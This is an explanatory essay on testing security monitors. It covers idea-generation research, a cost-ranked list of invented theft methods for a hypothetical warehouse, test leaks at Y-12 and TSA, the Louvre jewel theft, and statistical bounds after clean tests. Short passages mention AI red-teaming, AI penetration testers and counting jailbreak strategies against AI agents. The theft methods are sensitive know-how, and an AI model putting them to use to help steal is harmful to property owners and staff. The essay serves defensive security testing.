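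In brainwriting, people write their ideas down and pass them round, so everyone can work at once instead of waiting for a turn. Paulus, Korde and colleagues tried it with staff at a high-technology company for *Asynchronous Brainstorming in an Industrial Setting* (2015). They found that alternating between group and solitary writing can increase the number of ideas. In the second of their two studies, participants who periodically reviewed the ideas did best. Runa Korde and Paul Paulus later compared alternation with working only alone or only in a group, and alternation produced the most ideas, according to the abstract that Jeremy Utley quotes in *Alternate Solo & Team*.

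These experiments mostly count ideas, but the owner needs one that is simple and works. More ideas help if each has some chance of being such an attack. If that chance were 2% and independent for each idea, a list of 32 would contain at least one 48% of the time, and a list of 84 would contain at least one 82% of the time. The gain is smaller when the extra ideas are variations on the first few.

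### Criticism and dissent

Diehl and Stroebe also tested the effect of fear of judgement. Students working alone averaged about 47 ideas per topic when nobody was evaluating them, but about 26 when they believed judges were listening or other students would later watch a recording in class. This supports Johnston's advice to keep managers out of the room. In groups, however, fear of judgement explained much less of the loss of ideas than waiting for a turn did.

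Agreement is a different danger. Once a team has settled on the electronic attack, the owner might appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, compared such advocates with people who really disagreed. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one experiment. Each participant discussed a compensation case with other people whose arguments were in fact preprogrammed. In some sessions, one of these people argued for a much higher payment, either as a sincere opinion or as a devil's advocate appointed by the experimenter. The arguments were the same either way, and participants afterwards listed their thoughts about the case.

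The assigned advocate mainly led people to think up more support for what they already believed. A second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) measured the number and quality of solutions people proposed, and varied whether they knew the advocate's real opinion. Sincere dissent again did better than any version of the assigned role.

A red team could therefore recruit somebody who already believes that the monitor is weak, such as a guard who has complained about it for years. Even a sincere dissenter may fail to persuade others, though. A few junior Israeli intelligence staff believed that Hamas could carry out its captured plan, but most of their seniors remained unconvinced.

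Nemeth's later work also casts doubt on the ban on criticism. In an experiment in the United States and France, groups told to debate and even criticise each other's ideas produced more ideas than groups that followed the usual brainstorming rules. This needn't contradict the finding about judges, since arguing with an equal may feel different from being judged. A sensible compromise is to have people write down ideas alone, without criticism, and then argue about the combined list.

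### Asking for cheapness directly

The methods described so far don't favour cheap attacks over expensive ones. The obvious remedy is to limit the testers to, say, $100, one weekend and tools from an ordinary hardware shop. Any attack they demonstrate within these limits is cheap by definition. Nobody seems to have tested whether such limits lead people to find more cheap attacks. The limits should apply only to carrying out the attack, because some of the cheapest attacks, such as lock bumping, took a long time to discover.

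There is better evidence for giving novices and experts separate roles. Nosco, Marrero and colleagues, in *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, think hackers tend to choose one piece of software and study it in depth without any sign that they will succeed. They propose that novices try the simplest possible thing on many programs, give up quickly and write down what stopped them. Experts then take over the programs the novices gave up on.

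They tested this with 12 people from US Cyber Command, divided into two teams of similar experience. One team spent a week on two programs from a common type of router software, while the other could choose among about 1,000. The teams then swapped. Both used fuzzers, tools that feed a program many altered inputs and watch for crashes. The researchers ran each team's set-ups three times. The broad search found 23 to 49 distinct bugs per run, compared with two to four for the deep search. The broad search also found more serious kinds of bug.

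Nosco and colleagues acknowledge that 1,000 programs contain more bugs than two, and that the two were harder than average. They consider this part of the case for searching broadly, which is fair if an attacker can choose any target, but the result is less useful to someone who has to protect one particular program. The researchers also led the teams. Because each team mixed novices with more experienced people, the experiment compared breadth with depth, not a novice team with an expert one. However, all 12 participants said the broad search was easier for a novice to contribute to. For the warehouse, the equivalent would be having two inexperienced people spend ten minutes on every door, window, phone number and delivery, then give the experts their notes.

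Testers may prefer impressive attacks because those earn more credit, so the owner could pay more for cheap ones. One possible rule is

reward = $3,000 − cost of repeating the attack,

with a minimum of zero. A $400 attack earns $2,600 and a $50,000 attack earns nothing. Somebody other than the tester should repeat the attack from written instructions and record the cost, or testers will have a reason to understate it. This scheme is untested. The closest published idea is an auction that the computer scientist Andy Ozment proposed, which Maillart and colleagues summarise. The reward for a bug starts low and rises until somebody reports one, and only the first person gets paid. It pays best for whatever everyone has overlooked longest, however simple it is, but choosing the starting price and the rate of increase is difficult.

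Another approach is to ask how the monitor could fail by accident. For example, wind might set off the fence sensor, a lorry might block a camera, or the guard might be on the phone when the alarm sounds. A thief can easily imitate any of these, and staff will already have an innocent explanation, as the officers at Y-12 did for the hammering. A thief can also wait for the accident to happen, which Johnston calls "wait and pounce". But he warns elsewhere against treating security failures as random faults, because an attacker chooses the moment. How often an accident happens is therefore a poor guide to the risk of an attack. The question plausibly helps people find weaknesses, but no experiment has measured whether it does.

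Open calls combine several of these methods. In 2016, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a programme called Improv. DARPA invited engineers, scientists and skilled hobbyists to show how someone could turn products on general sale into a threat to the US military, and asked for working prototypes within about 90 days. Improv therefore brought in outsiders, restricted their materials and gave them little time. But an open call has no comparison group, so even good ideas wouldn't show that DARPA's staff or usual contractors would have missed them. Bug bounties provide better evidence that a crowd finds things an individual doesn't, though only for software.

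### Language models as a source of ideas

A language model can write hundreds of attack ideas in a few minutes, without the turn-taking that slows group brainstorming. Repetition is the main problem. When Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) had a model produce 4,000 research project ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct.

People who use the same model also end up with similar ideas. In *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (2025), Lennart Meincke and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which some participants had used ChatGPT. When asked to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, nine participants who had used ChatGPT independently called theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The penetration testers who shared an AI assistant in the trial by Yu and colleagues may have converged similarly.

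Switching between models helps less than one might expect. *Artificial Hivemind* (Liwei Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models and found that different models often gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Better instructions may help more. In earlier work, Meincke and colleagues had a model list short product ideas first, then make them bolder and more different. The resulting ideas were almost as varied as those from groups of people.

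A model's ideas can also seem better when described than when carried out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned research ideas to 43 experts, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out. When reviewers scored the results, scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for those from human experts. A red team that ranks attacks from written descriptions could likewise overrate a model's ideas, which is a good reason to develop the leading ones a little, as in Johnston's seventh step, before choosing among them.

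None of the experiments on idea generation involved attacks on a monitor, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they used. An owner can check a current model for repetition in an afternoon by requesting 200 attacks and counting how many are distinct. It makes sense to do this after people have written their own lists, because seeing examples early tends to make people fixate on them.

### A warehouse with cameras and badges

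Suppose the company opens a second warehouse. Staff badges open the outer door and the stockroom, and one guard sits at a desk, watching the cameras and signing for deliveries. The owner wants to know how someone could most cheaply steal $5,000 worth of stock. The figures that follow are invented.

The owner recruits two professional testers, a forklift driver, a cleaner, and an accountant from another site who has never seen the building. Each spends 20 minutes alone writing down ways to steal the stock with $100 and a weekend. The testers write 14 and 12 ideas, the driver 9, the accountant 8, and the cleaner 6, making 49 in all.

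Next, somebody merges the lists. Two ideas count as the same only if they exploit the same weakness and need about the same resources, so "borrow a badge" and "copy a badge" stay separate. That leaves 33 ideas. Whoever merges the lists should also record how many lists contained each idea, because the overlap helps estimate how many attacks nobody has found. The five people then meet, read the whole list and argue about it, which adds seven more. A language model supplies 200 suggestions, of which 38 are distinct and five are new. The final list has 45 attacks.

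Eight of them involve bribery, force or the fire alarm. The owner enters these in the exclusion register. The team spends a few minutes developing each of the remaining 37 and estimates the five costs along with the chance of success. Six of them look like this:

| Attack | Money | Skill | Time | Equipment | Inside knowledge | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee puts stock in the rubbish cage and collects it from the yard after closing | $0 | None | 1 hour | A car | When the rubbish goes out | 0.8 |
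| A stranger with a large box follows a worker through the staff door | $10 | Confidence | 1 hour | A box | None | 0.5 |
| A former temporary worker uses a badge that nobody cancelled | $0 | None | 2 hours | The badge | Where the stock is | 0.5 |
| A stranger poses as a driver while the guard is busy with deliveries | $60 | Some acting | 4 hours | A van and a bright jacket | Delivery times, visible from the street | 0.4 |
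| A thief copies an employee's badge | $300 | Some electronics | 10 hours | A card copier | The type of card | 0.8 |
| A thief replaces the live camera pictures with old ones | $4,000 | Expert | 120 hours | Specialised electronics | How the cameras are wired | 0.5 |

To compare the attacks, the team values a thief's time at $20 an hour and divides by the chance of success:

cost per successful theft = (money + $20 × hours) / chance of success.

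The rubbish cage costs $25, following a worker $60, the old badge $80, the false driver $350, the copied badge $625 and replacing the camera pictures $12,800. Following a worker and replacing the camera pictures have the same chance of success, so following a worker also ranks higher under Johnston's tie-breaker.

Some of this ranking would change with different success rates. If following a worker succeeds only a quarter of the time, it costs $120 and drops below the old badge. The camera attack would stay last even if it never failed, because it would still cost $6,400.

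The cost of getting caught matters more. If each failure costs the thief the equivalent of $2,000, that adds $2,000 × (1 − p) / p to the cost of a success. The rubbish cage stays first at $525, but the copied badge moves up to second at $1,125, ahead of following a worker at $2,060. A cautious thief may well pay more for a reliable attack. But a stranger who fails to get through the staff door can usually say he is lost and walk away, so the same penalty shouldn't apply to every attack.

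Skill and inside knowledge are hard to express as a price. They affect how many people could carry out the attack. Perhaps 40 employees could use the rubbish cage, while almost anyone could carry a box through a door. The owner should keep skill and inside knowledge visible in their own columns instead of converting them into points and adding them up.

The budget allows three live tests. The owner chooses the rubbish cage, because it is cheapest and the cameras would show nothing unusual, and following a worker, because anyone could do it. For the third, the false driver is a better choice than the copied badge. It tests the guard at the desk, whom the camera system depends on, and the team can check the badge attack by trying a copier on a spare card in the office. The old badge doesn't need a live test either. Somebody can compare the list of active badges with the payroll and cancel the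 ones that shouldn't work.

The camera attack goes into the exclusion register with its estimated price. It may become worth testing if the owner later fixes the five cheaper routes.

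## Running a realistic test and acting on what it finds

The owner of the second warehouse has chosen three attacks to test live: stock hidden in the rubbish cage, a stranger carrying a box to the staff door, and someone posing as a driver at the guard's desk. The results will be useful only if the staff behave as they do on an ordinary day.

Suppose the guard catches 30% of false drivers on an ordinary day, but 90% when he suspects a test. If he suspects a test half the time, the measured rate is

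0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6,

or twice what a real thief would face.

He may suspect a test because his manager told him which week it would be, because he remembers the testers from last year, or because tests always happen on a Tuesday morning. Warnings can also go out more widely. According to Defense Daily, an internal message at the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, described a team of covert testers as a couple, with an ID photograph that didn't match the woman's appearance. A TSA official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes of its broadcast.

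Other test conditions improve the result even if the guard suspects nothing. Someone may fix the broken camera the day before, or put the most alert guard on the desk. Because a test usually stops short of the real crime, an umpire also has to decide what would have happened next, as the controllers did in Millennium Challenge 2002.

### The Y-12 exercise of June 2003

*Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), a report by the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, describes most of these conditions at Y-12, the nuclear weapons plant that three trespassers broke into in 2012.

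A live exercise at Y-12 cost between $50,000 and $85,000, so the site simulated attacks on a computer and checked only some of them with real guards. On 26 June 2003, it ran four live exercises to collect realistic data for its security plan. The simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two. When the guards won all four, the site's federal manager became suspicious.

Inspectors found that two of the guards taking part had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected what they did or what they told others. But when the inspectors watched the simulations, they saw that certain events would reveal which attack was under way. An expert on the software at Sandia National Laboratories agreed that watching the simulations beforehand would give away too much. Some guards also told the inspectors that after the first attack, word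 of the order of the other three had spread through the lower ranks. The inspectors concluded that the results were tainted and unreliable, but they did not establish that the guards would otherwise have lost.

The inspectors then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors from the Oak Ridge complex, which includes Y-12. Several described leaks that went back to the mid-1980s and spanned multiple contractors, as well as a range of other tricks.

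| What people described | How it would improve the result |
|---|---|
| About three weeks before one exercise, managers told guards the building, the target, the number of attackers and the place of a diversion | Guards could prepare a special plan |
| A guard followed the attackers as they toured the buildings before an exercise | Guards could guess the target |
| Staff parked trucks where guards would need cover | The site was easier to defend than usual |
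| Managers swapped in the best-prepared guards and kept six or seven extra ones armed and ready | The shift was larger and better than usual |
| Guards removed the batteries from their laser equipment, or covered its sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline | Shots that hit them did not count |

These exercises rely on laser equipment to register who has been shot. Newer equipment, bought in 2000, couldn't stop anyone from smearing mud on a sensor, but it kept data that could expose some kinds of tampering. Nobody had reconstructed that data for the two tests the inspectors reviewed.

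Nobody produced a document to support the older allegations. Two employees of Wackenhut, the company that supplied the guards, denied leaking anything. They said guards trained for the most vulnerable places, which were also where the tests took place, so a colleague who didn't know this might think the plan had leaked. That could explain why guards had rehearsed at the right building, but not why batteries were missing. One of the two said he knew of tampering years earlier, and that managers had acted when they caught someone. A Wackenhut official had also admitted that extra guards had taken part in past tests. The company said it had since begun taking a "snapshot" of where guards were at a given moment and starting the exercise with those guards.

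Wackenhut both helped plan the tests and defended the site in them, and the government assessed its performance when setting its fee. The inspectors recommended that officials consider whether one contractor should do both jobs. NNSA, the agency in charge of the plant, accepted the findings and recommendations.

The manager noticed the problem because the result differed from what the simulations had predicted. If they had predicted four wins, the leak would have produced the expected result. A surprising result doesn't prove cheating, since the simulation may be wrong, but it is a reason to ask questions.

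### Covert tests at American airports

Repeating a test with different testers is a more direct check. TSA's covert testers pose as passengers and try to carry guns or simulated bombs through security. In 2015, a contractor ran the same tests that TSA's local staff had been running at their own airports, and screeners did worse. TSA concluded that its earlier figures probably overstated how well screeners performed, partly because local staff had trouble keeping their tests secret. *Aviation Security* (2019), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, examines what TSA did next.

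TSA made the comparison permanent. Local teams kept testing their own airports, and headquarters teams travelled to repeat some of the tests. GAO analysed about 12,000 tests from the 2017 fiscal year and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. For checked baggage, the two sets of results agreed well enough to meet TSA's standard. At passenger checkpoints, the headquarters teams found lower detection rates in all three six-month periods. The gap was larger than the standard allowed each time, although it generally narrowed towards the end. The detection rates are classified.

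GAO's staff also watched 22 of these tests, in which screeners passed every local test and failed many headquarters ones. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, a screener said that officers often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. The test items also varied, because about 80 local teams assembled their own, partly from parts they bought themselves. Some of the gap between local and headquarters results may therefore reflect how difficult the bags were rather than whether screeners had been warned.

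From 2018, TSA judged airport directors partly on how closely the results of local tests matched those of headquarters tests. A director could meet that target by keeping local tests secret from screeners, or by warning screeners about the headquarters team, since TSA notified him before its testing began. GAO reported no case of such a warning, but an owner who rewards agreement between two tests should make sure that the person rewarded can't influence both.

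A separate TSA office, Inspection, had better methods. It didn't tell the airport's director about a test until immediately before it began. It tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, because its managers had found no reliable way to stop word from spreading. Testers had a cover story for their trip and couldn't return to the same airport within a set period. Headquarters built and packed every test item the same way. The office also decided in advance which results it would exclude, such as those from a screener who had already been tested with the same item, so that nobody could discard awkward results later.

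Keeping a test secret doesn't help if it uses the wrong route. TSA's 2016 risk assessment included 20 attack scenarios in dedicated expedited lanes, where approved passengers keep their shoes and belts on and leave laptops in their bags. Of the 30 scenarios that local and headquarters teams used in the 2017 fiscal year, only one involved such a lane. The officials who chose them said they relied mainly on professional judgement and wanted to cover the full range of screening procedures. Covering the full range makes sense for checking whether staff follow procedures, but an attacker would rather face fewer of them. A count of scenarios doesn't measure risk, so it doesn't show how many tests belonged in those lanes, but one in 30 looks low.

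### What happened to the airport findings

In 2015, TSA set up a process to fix weaknesses across the agency. By September 2018, Inspection had submitted nine weaknesses, and the process had formally resolved none of them. TSA had closed one after two years, but only because the office involved had changed its policy. The other eight had been open for between four months and two and a half years. Three of those had waited four, five and seven months before someone took responsibility for them that September.

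TSA told GAO that some repairs needed new technology and work from several offices, and that staff introduced temporary measures in the meantime. These are reasonable explanations for a slow repair, but they don't explain why it took seven months to decide who was responsible for it. Changes of leadership and staff had delayed two of the repairs for more than two years.

GAO now lists all nine of its recommendations as implemented. Under TSA's revised rules, each weakness must have an executive sponsor, as well as an owner and a plan within 60 days of submission. TSA reviews progress every quarter and refers missed deadlines to its top leaders. It also reviewed its old test results and found them too unreliable for national analysis. In March 2020, it replaced the old tests with Index Testing, which uses standard items and specially trained teams. These are changes to procedure, though, and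 because detection rates are secret, outsiders can't tell whether screeners now catch more.

Spending and completed paperwork can be misleading signs of progress. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2019), the watchdog of TSA's parent department, told Congress about repeat tests of checked-baggage screening reported in 2014. The tests showed no improvement since 2009, although TSA had spent $540 million on equipment and $11 million on training.

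Another finding was held up despite the new rules. In July 2025, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem allowed passengers to keep their shoes on at checkpoints. Covert tests by the inspector general raised doubts about whether the scanners could detect threats in footwear, and he sent the secretary an urgent letter on 26 August. The department then restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. The final report came out in November. TSA's reply was due by 30 January 2026, but the inspector general was still waiting for it in early March.

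The department disputes this account. IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning* reports that officials said they had taken all the recommended steps and cited more than 1,000 red-team tests. The inspector general said he had received no evidence that they had taken the steps. The number of tests is weak evidence unless we know how many involved shoes and who ran them. It's also unclear how much information the restriction kept from TSA. The agency's acting head testified that she had read the final report in November and agreed with it, according to a letter quoted in *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office.

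The same department had moved much faster ten years earlier, under a secretary who had the power to order repairs and wanted to hear the bad news. Roth, the inspector general at the time, told senators that the secretary summoned TSA's leaders within 24 hours of seeing preliminary results from covert tests in 2015. Roth (2016) later testified that changes had begun well before the audit was final, and that TSA had drawn up a list of 22 major corrective actions.

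### The balcony at the Louvre

On 19 October 2025, thieves raised a lifting platform to a first-floor balcony of the Louvre in daylight, broke a window and stole eight pieces of the French crown jewels, valued at €88 million. The museum had been warned about that route years earlier. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) records the account of the theft that the head of the official inquiry and his colleagues gave under oath to members of parliament.

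The window alarm went off within two seconds, and the display case alarms went off instantly. Staff followed their instructions and moved visitors to safety. A test that ended when the alarm sounded would have shown no faults.

Only one of the two cameras near the balcony was on. Its picture was poor, but it clearly showed the thieves preparing and the platform going up. The control room had too few screens to show every camera, so nobody brought up the picture until 9:38, more than two minutes after an employee had called the police. The caller hadn't said exactly where the thieves were. The police headed for the glass pyramid, passed the thieves as they were leaving, and then met museum staff who sent them back towards the river.

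Investigators think guards or police could have stopped the escape if they had had about 30 more seconds. The museum could have gained that time without a better alarm system if someone watching the camera had raised the alarm before the break-in, if stronger glass had held for longer than a few seconds, or if the caller had given the right location.

The jeweller Van Cleef & Arpels had audited the gallery's security and recommended strengthening both the display cases and the window. Its audit included a photograph showing the route. The museum replaced the cases but did little about the window glass, because one department ran the exhibition spaces and another ran the palace. Apart from a new lock fitted in 2022, the balcony door had hardly changed since 2003.

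The inquiry's head dated the audit to 2018, while other accounts date it to 2019. The difference matters because the museum refurbished the gallery in 2018 and decided then not to add a second pane or put back a grille. If the audit came later, the managers made that decision without it, and the failure was that nobody reconsidered the decision afterwards.

Jean-Luc Martinez, the museum's director until 2021, has cited fire safety to explain the lack of a grille. That may have been a real constraint, since a grille that keeps thieves out can also obstruct firefighters. But it doesn't explain why the glass stayed weak or why nobody watched the balcony more closely to compensate. The museum has since installed a grille, which suggests that security and fire safety were compatible.

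When investigators interviewed the museum's general administrator and his deputy in 2025, around the day after the theft, neither knew about the jeweller's audit or a 2017 audit by a national security institute. The investigators got the 2017 audit from Martinez and received the jeweller's five days after they started work. A week after the theft, the head of surveillance wrote to the director that nobody had envisaged such a scenario, although someone had both envisaged and photographed it.

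The audit's warning deserved attention even without hindsight, and even among the many weak points that an audit of a 37-hectare palace can list, because it concerned the gallery that held the crown jewels. The museum's own risk register, which its board approved every year, made the danger look small by scoring intrusion at 8 out of 64, down from 12 a year earlier, and marking it green. Portier and Corbière (2026), in *La protection du patrimoine national et la sécurisation des musées*, also conclude that the museum knew of its security flaws but did not prioritize them.

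A large plan also delayed small repairs. The Louvre began working on a security master plan in 2017, with completion due in 2033. It had spent only €3 million of the €83 million budget before the theft, according to The Straits Times' *After a year in turmoil, the Louvre faces uncertain future* (2026). The investigators told parliament that such a plan shouldn't hold up urgent work. *Situation du musée du Louvre à Paris* (Grégoire, 2026) recounts that a report the museum had commissioned from the Paris police reached management on 29 August 2025, seven weeks before the theft. That was probably too late to install new cameras, but the museum still had time to post a guard by the window.

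The director, Laurence des Cars, resigned in February 2026. The museum has had a dedicated security director since July and has promised to invest about €20 million a year until 2032. The chairman of the Senate's culture committee told AFP in October that the necessary change in security culture had not yet happened.

### Running the warehouse test

The warehouse owner first has to decide who may know about the test. The lawyer must know, and so must someone who can halt it if a guard reaches for a weapon or a tester gets stuck. The owner can tell a duty manager at the alarm company on the morning of the test, so that a real alarm still brings the police. The guards' supervisor and employer shouldn't know. A list of who learned of the test and when will help trace a leak.

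Testers then choose their own times within a period of, say, six weeks, including evenings and weekends. They should be strangers to the staff and use a different van and box each time. Once the guard has caught one false driver, he will be looking for the next, so later results are less representative of an ordinary day. During the test, managers keep the same staff on duty and repair only dangerous faults.

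Before the test, the team writes down the result it expects. It has already estimated the three attacks' chances of success at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. If those estimates are right and the attacks are independent, all three will fail only

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06,

or 6% of the time. If that happens, the estimates may have been too high, but the owner should also ask whether someone warned the guard.

Outsiders should repeat a sample of the tests. Suppose managers across the company's warehouses report that staff caught the intruder in 32 of 40 tests, or 80%. Outsiders repeat ten of them, chosen at random, and staff catch only five. If the true rate were 80%, staff would catch five or fewer about 3% of the time, so the managers' figure is probably too high. With only three repeats, a similarly poor result (one catch or none) would happen by chance about 10% of the time, so a small sample can reveal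 only a large gap. The outsiders must also use the same methods as the original testers, or the change in methods could explain the difference in results.

For each attack, the team keeps a record like this one, with invented details:

| What to record | Entry for the false driver |
|---|---|
| Expected result | 0.4 chance of success |
| Who knew, and since when | Owner and lawyer for three weeks, alarm company's duty manager since 7 a.m. |
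| Conditions | Thursday, rain, one guard at the desk, yard camera broken |
| Times | Van arrives at 4:40 p.m., guard speaks to driver at 4:46, van leaves with six boxes at 4:52 |
| Cost to the attacker | $60, four hours, a van and a bright jacket, some acting, delivery times seen from the street |
| What happened | Guard was signing for another delivery and assumed the two drivers were together |
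| Umpire's rulings | None, because the testers took real boxes and returned them |

The team records costs under the same five headings as its earlier estimates so that it can correct its ranking. The recorded times show which part of the monitor was slow, and would have revealed the shortage of screens at the Louvre. If an umpire has to make a ruling, the team should record the result with and without it.

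"What happened" should be a plain description. TSA's testers had to attribute each failure to a screener's lack of knowledge, lack of skill, or failure to treat a procedure as important. GAO found that headquarters testers often chose one of these by default after ruling out the other two. All three causes were about the screener, so testers had nowhere to record that the procedure itself was bad. At the warehouse, a tester limited to these causes would send the guard for training, when it may be better to put a second person at the desk during deliveries.

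### Getting the findings repaired

The testers send the report directly to the owner, the board and the head of security at the same time. The head of security can add objections but can't edit the findings. The report has to stay confidential because it explains how to rob the building, but anyone making a repair needs at least the part that concerns it. Each new manager should also receive a list of the open findings on arrival, because at the Louvre that knowledge was lost when the people who had it left.

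Every finding gets a deadline and a named owner with the budget and authority to fix it. A weakness that crosses departments needs one owner for the whole route, since separate owners for the display case and the window can each finish their part and still leave the jewels exposed. TSA allows 60 days to name an owner and agree on a plan, but that is longer than a warehouse should need, and a week should be enough to name the owner. If a deadline is missed, the finding goes to the board.

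The owner shouldn't delay cheap repairs until expensive ones are ready. For example, someone can check the rubbish cage at closing time tomorrow, even if a new camera system is due next year. Such a temporary measure needs its own end date.

The person responsible for the repair can't close the finding until a tester has tried the same attack again, along with an obvious variation, such as hiding the stock in the recycling instead of the rubbish. If staff catch both attempts without knowing that a test is on, that person can close the finding and schedule another check in a few months, when people have stopped being careful.

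Sometimes the right decision is to leave a weakness unfixed. For example, a fire officer may refuse to allow a lock on the staff door. The board then records the decision in the exclusion register, with a substitute such as an alarm that sounds when the door stays open. When the entry expires, somebody asks the fire officer again whether a lock is allowed.

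## What a test with no successful attack proves

Suppose the warehouse owner repairs every weakness found in the first test and commissions a second test, in which the staff catch every intruder. When no attack in a test succeeds, the outcome is called a clean result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that when red-team tests of AI models find no risks, the risks aren't necessarily low, and that testers with little access or few resources often miss bugs. Still, a clean result puts an upper bound on how often the attacks in the test can succeed.

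### What 60 failed attempts rule out

Assume that each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run of failures is hard to explain, so statisticians conventionally rule out any p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

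The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so this limit is close to 3/n when n is large. The warehouse owner could afford only three live tests the first time, and after three failed attacks the limit is 63%. After 60 it is 4.9%, and it falls below 1% only after 299.

If the success rate were at the 4.9% limit, an attacker who made 60 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A program attacking a website can make 60 attempts in a minute, though a burglar rarely gets that many.

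The attempts may not be independent either. If the testers made ten attempts on each of six nights, and an unusually alert guard could stop all ten in a night, the evidence may be closer to six trials than to 60. The limit for six trials is 39%.

The limit also depends on how the testers divided their attempts. Suppose they tried each of six methods ten times. If one method works with probability q and the others never work, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − q)¹⁰, so the limit for the best method is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. A thief who knows which method works best could therefore succeed much more often than the 4.9% average, and a method that nobody tried could work every time.

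A tester who misses an attack method may keep missing it however many times the test is repeated. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 penetration tests by AI models on one deliberately weak target. The most reliable model fully exploited the target in 85% of its runs, but it never took a password from one service and tried it on another. Someone who relied on that model could run hundreds of tests without trying one of the simplest attacks.

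*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures how many strategies it takes to make an AI agent assist with something illicit. If an agent refuses throughout the test, the paper sensibly records that it withstood at least as many strategies as were tried, leaving open whether the next one would have worked. Medical researchers treat patients who are still alive at the end of a trial the same way.

### Estimating the attacks nobody found

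If a test finds some attacks, the overlap between the attacks that different testers found gives a rough idea of how many are left. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Say that one team finds 12 working attacks on the warehouse, another finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 12, or a third. If it found a third of all the attacks that exist, its 10 must be a third of the total, so

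N = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30.

The two teams found 12 and 10 attacks, with 4 in common, so together they know of 12 + 10 − 4 = 18. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30, which leaves 12 that neither team found. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. One fewer attack in common would raise the estimated total to 40, and one more would lower it to 24.

Many separate submissions, as in a bug bounty, can be analysed together. Suppose people send in 60 reports that describe 18 distinct attacks, of which 9 appear once and 3 appear twice. An estimator named after the statistician Anne Chao, Chao1, uses only the rare ones. Call the number of attacks that appear once f₁ and the number that appear twice f₂. The number that nobody has reported is then at least about

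f₁² / (2f₂) = 9² / (2 × 3) = 13.5,

for a total of 31.5 or more. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, uses a version with a small correction for sample size, which gives 13.3.

The reasoning is short. Suppose attack i turns up λᵢ times on average in this many reports, with the actual number following a Poisson distribution. The expected numbers of attacks that appear zero times, once and twice are then

Σe^(−λᵢ), Σλᵢe^(−λᵢ) and Σλᵢ²e^(−λᵢ) / 2.

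By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the second sum is at most twice the product of the first and third. Rearranging shows that Chao's formula gives a lower bound on the true expected number. The two are equal only if every attack is equally easy to find.

A related formula, Good–Turing, estimates the chance that the next report describes a new attack. Take one of the 60 reports at random and pretend it hasn't arrived yet. Its attack would be new only if none of the other 59 reports describes it, which is true of 9 reports. The estimate is therefore

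f₁ / n = 9 / 60 = 15%.

Many attacks can remain unreported even when the next report is unlikely to contain a new one. If 13.5 unreported attacks share that 15%, each would turn up in only about one report in 90. Attacks this rare among these reporters still matter because a thief needs only one of them.

A tester with no successful attacks to count can instead count the routes through the program that came up only once, as Böhme did. He ran a fuzzer on a widely used image library for a day to look for inputs that would crash it. None of the 125 million inputs did, but 95 of the routes they took through the program came up only once. Dividing 95 by 125 million puts the chance that the next input takes a new route at about one in 1.3 million. A crash would count as a new route, so the chance that the next input causes a crash is at most the same figure. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018)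 recommends this as an upper bound when a test has exposed no error.

For crashes alone, the 3/n rule gives a stricter limit of one in 42 million. The count of routes is more useful for judging progress. Twelve hours earlier, about one input in 142,000 took a new route, so the search was clearly finding new routes less often.

A red team can also count the approaches it tried, including those that failed. If 9 of its 60 failed attempts used an approach that was tried only once, about 15% of further attempts by the same people would probably use a new approach. But unlike a fuzzer's input, an approach that failed once might work later, so 15% isn't an upper limit on the chance of success. If the figure falls over time, the testers are running out of new ideas, but the warehouse may still have weaknesses they haven't thought of.

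### Why the estimates tend to be too low

All these estimates assume that the attacks testers found are a fair guide to the ones they missed. Fixation makes this doubtful, because people with the same training tend to find and miss the same attacks.

Suppose the warehouse has 30 weaknesses. Ten are taught in every security course, and each team finds 80% of those. Each team finds only 10% of the other 20, which the courses don't teach. On average, each team then finds 10 weaknesses, and the two teams have about 6.6 in common. Capture–recapture estimates the total as 10 × 10 / 6.6, or about 15. Since the teams know about 13 weaknesses between them, the owner would conclude that about two are left, when there are really about 17. A thief who never took a security course may find some of those 17 obvious.

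The estimate can also be too high if one team concentrates on the electronics and the other on the guards, because their findings will have little overlap. If there is no overlap, the estimate is infinite.

False reports also distort the count, because a mistake is often unique to the person who made it. If 3 of the 9 attacks reported once don't work, Chao's formula gives 6 missing attacks instead of 13.5. Automated scoring makes this worse. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes pattern-matching scorers that recognise 90% of successful attacks on an AI model but also flag 30% of harmless replies. If one attempt in 20 succeeds, about six in seven of the reported successes are false. Missed successes matter when a test reports none. After 60 apparent failures, recognising only 90% of successes raises the upper limit on the attack success rate from 4.9% to 5.4%.

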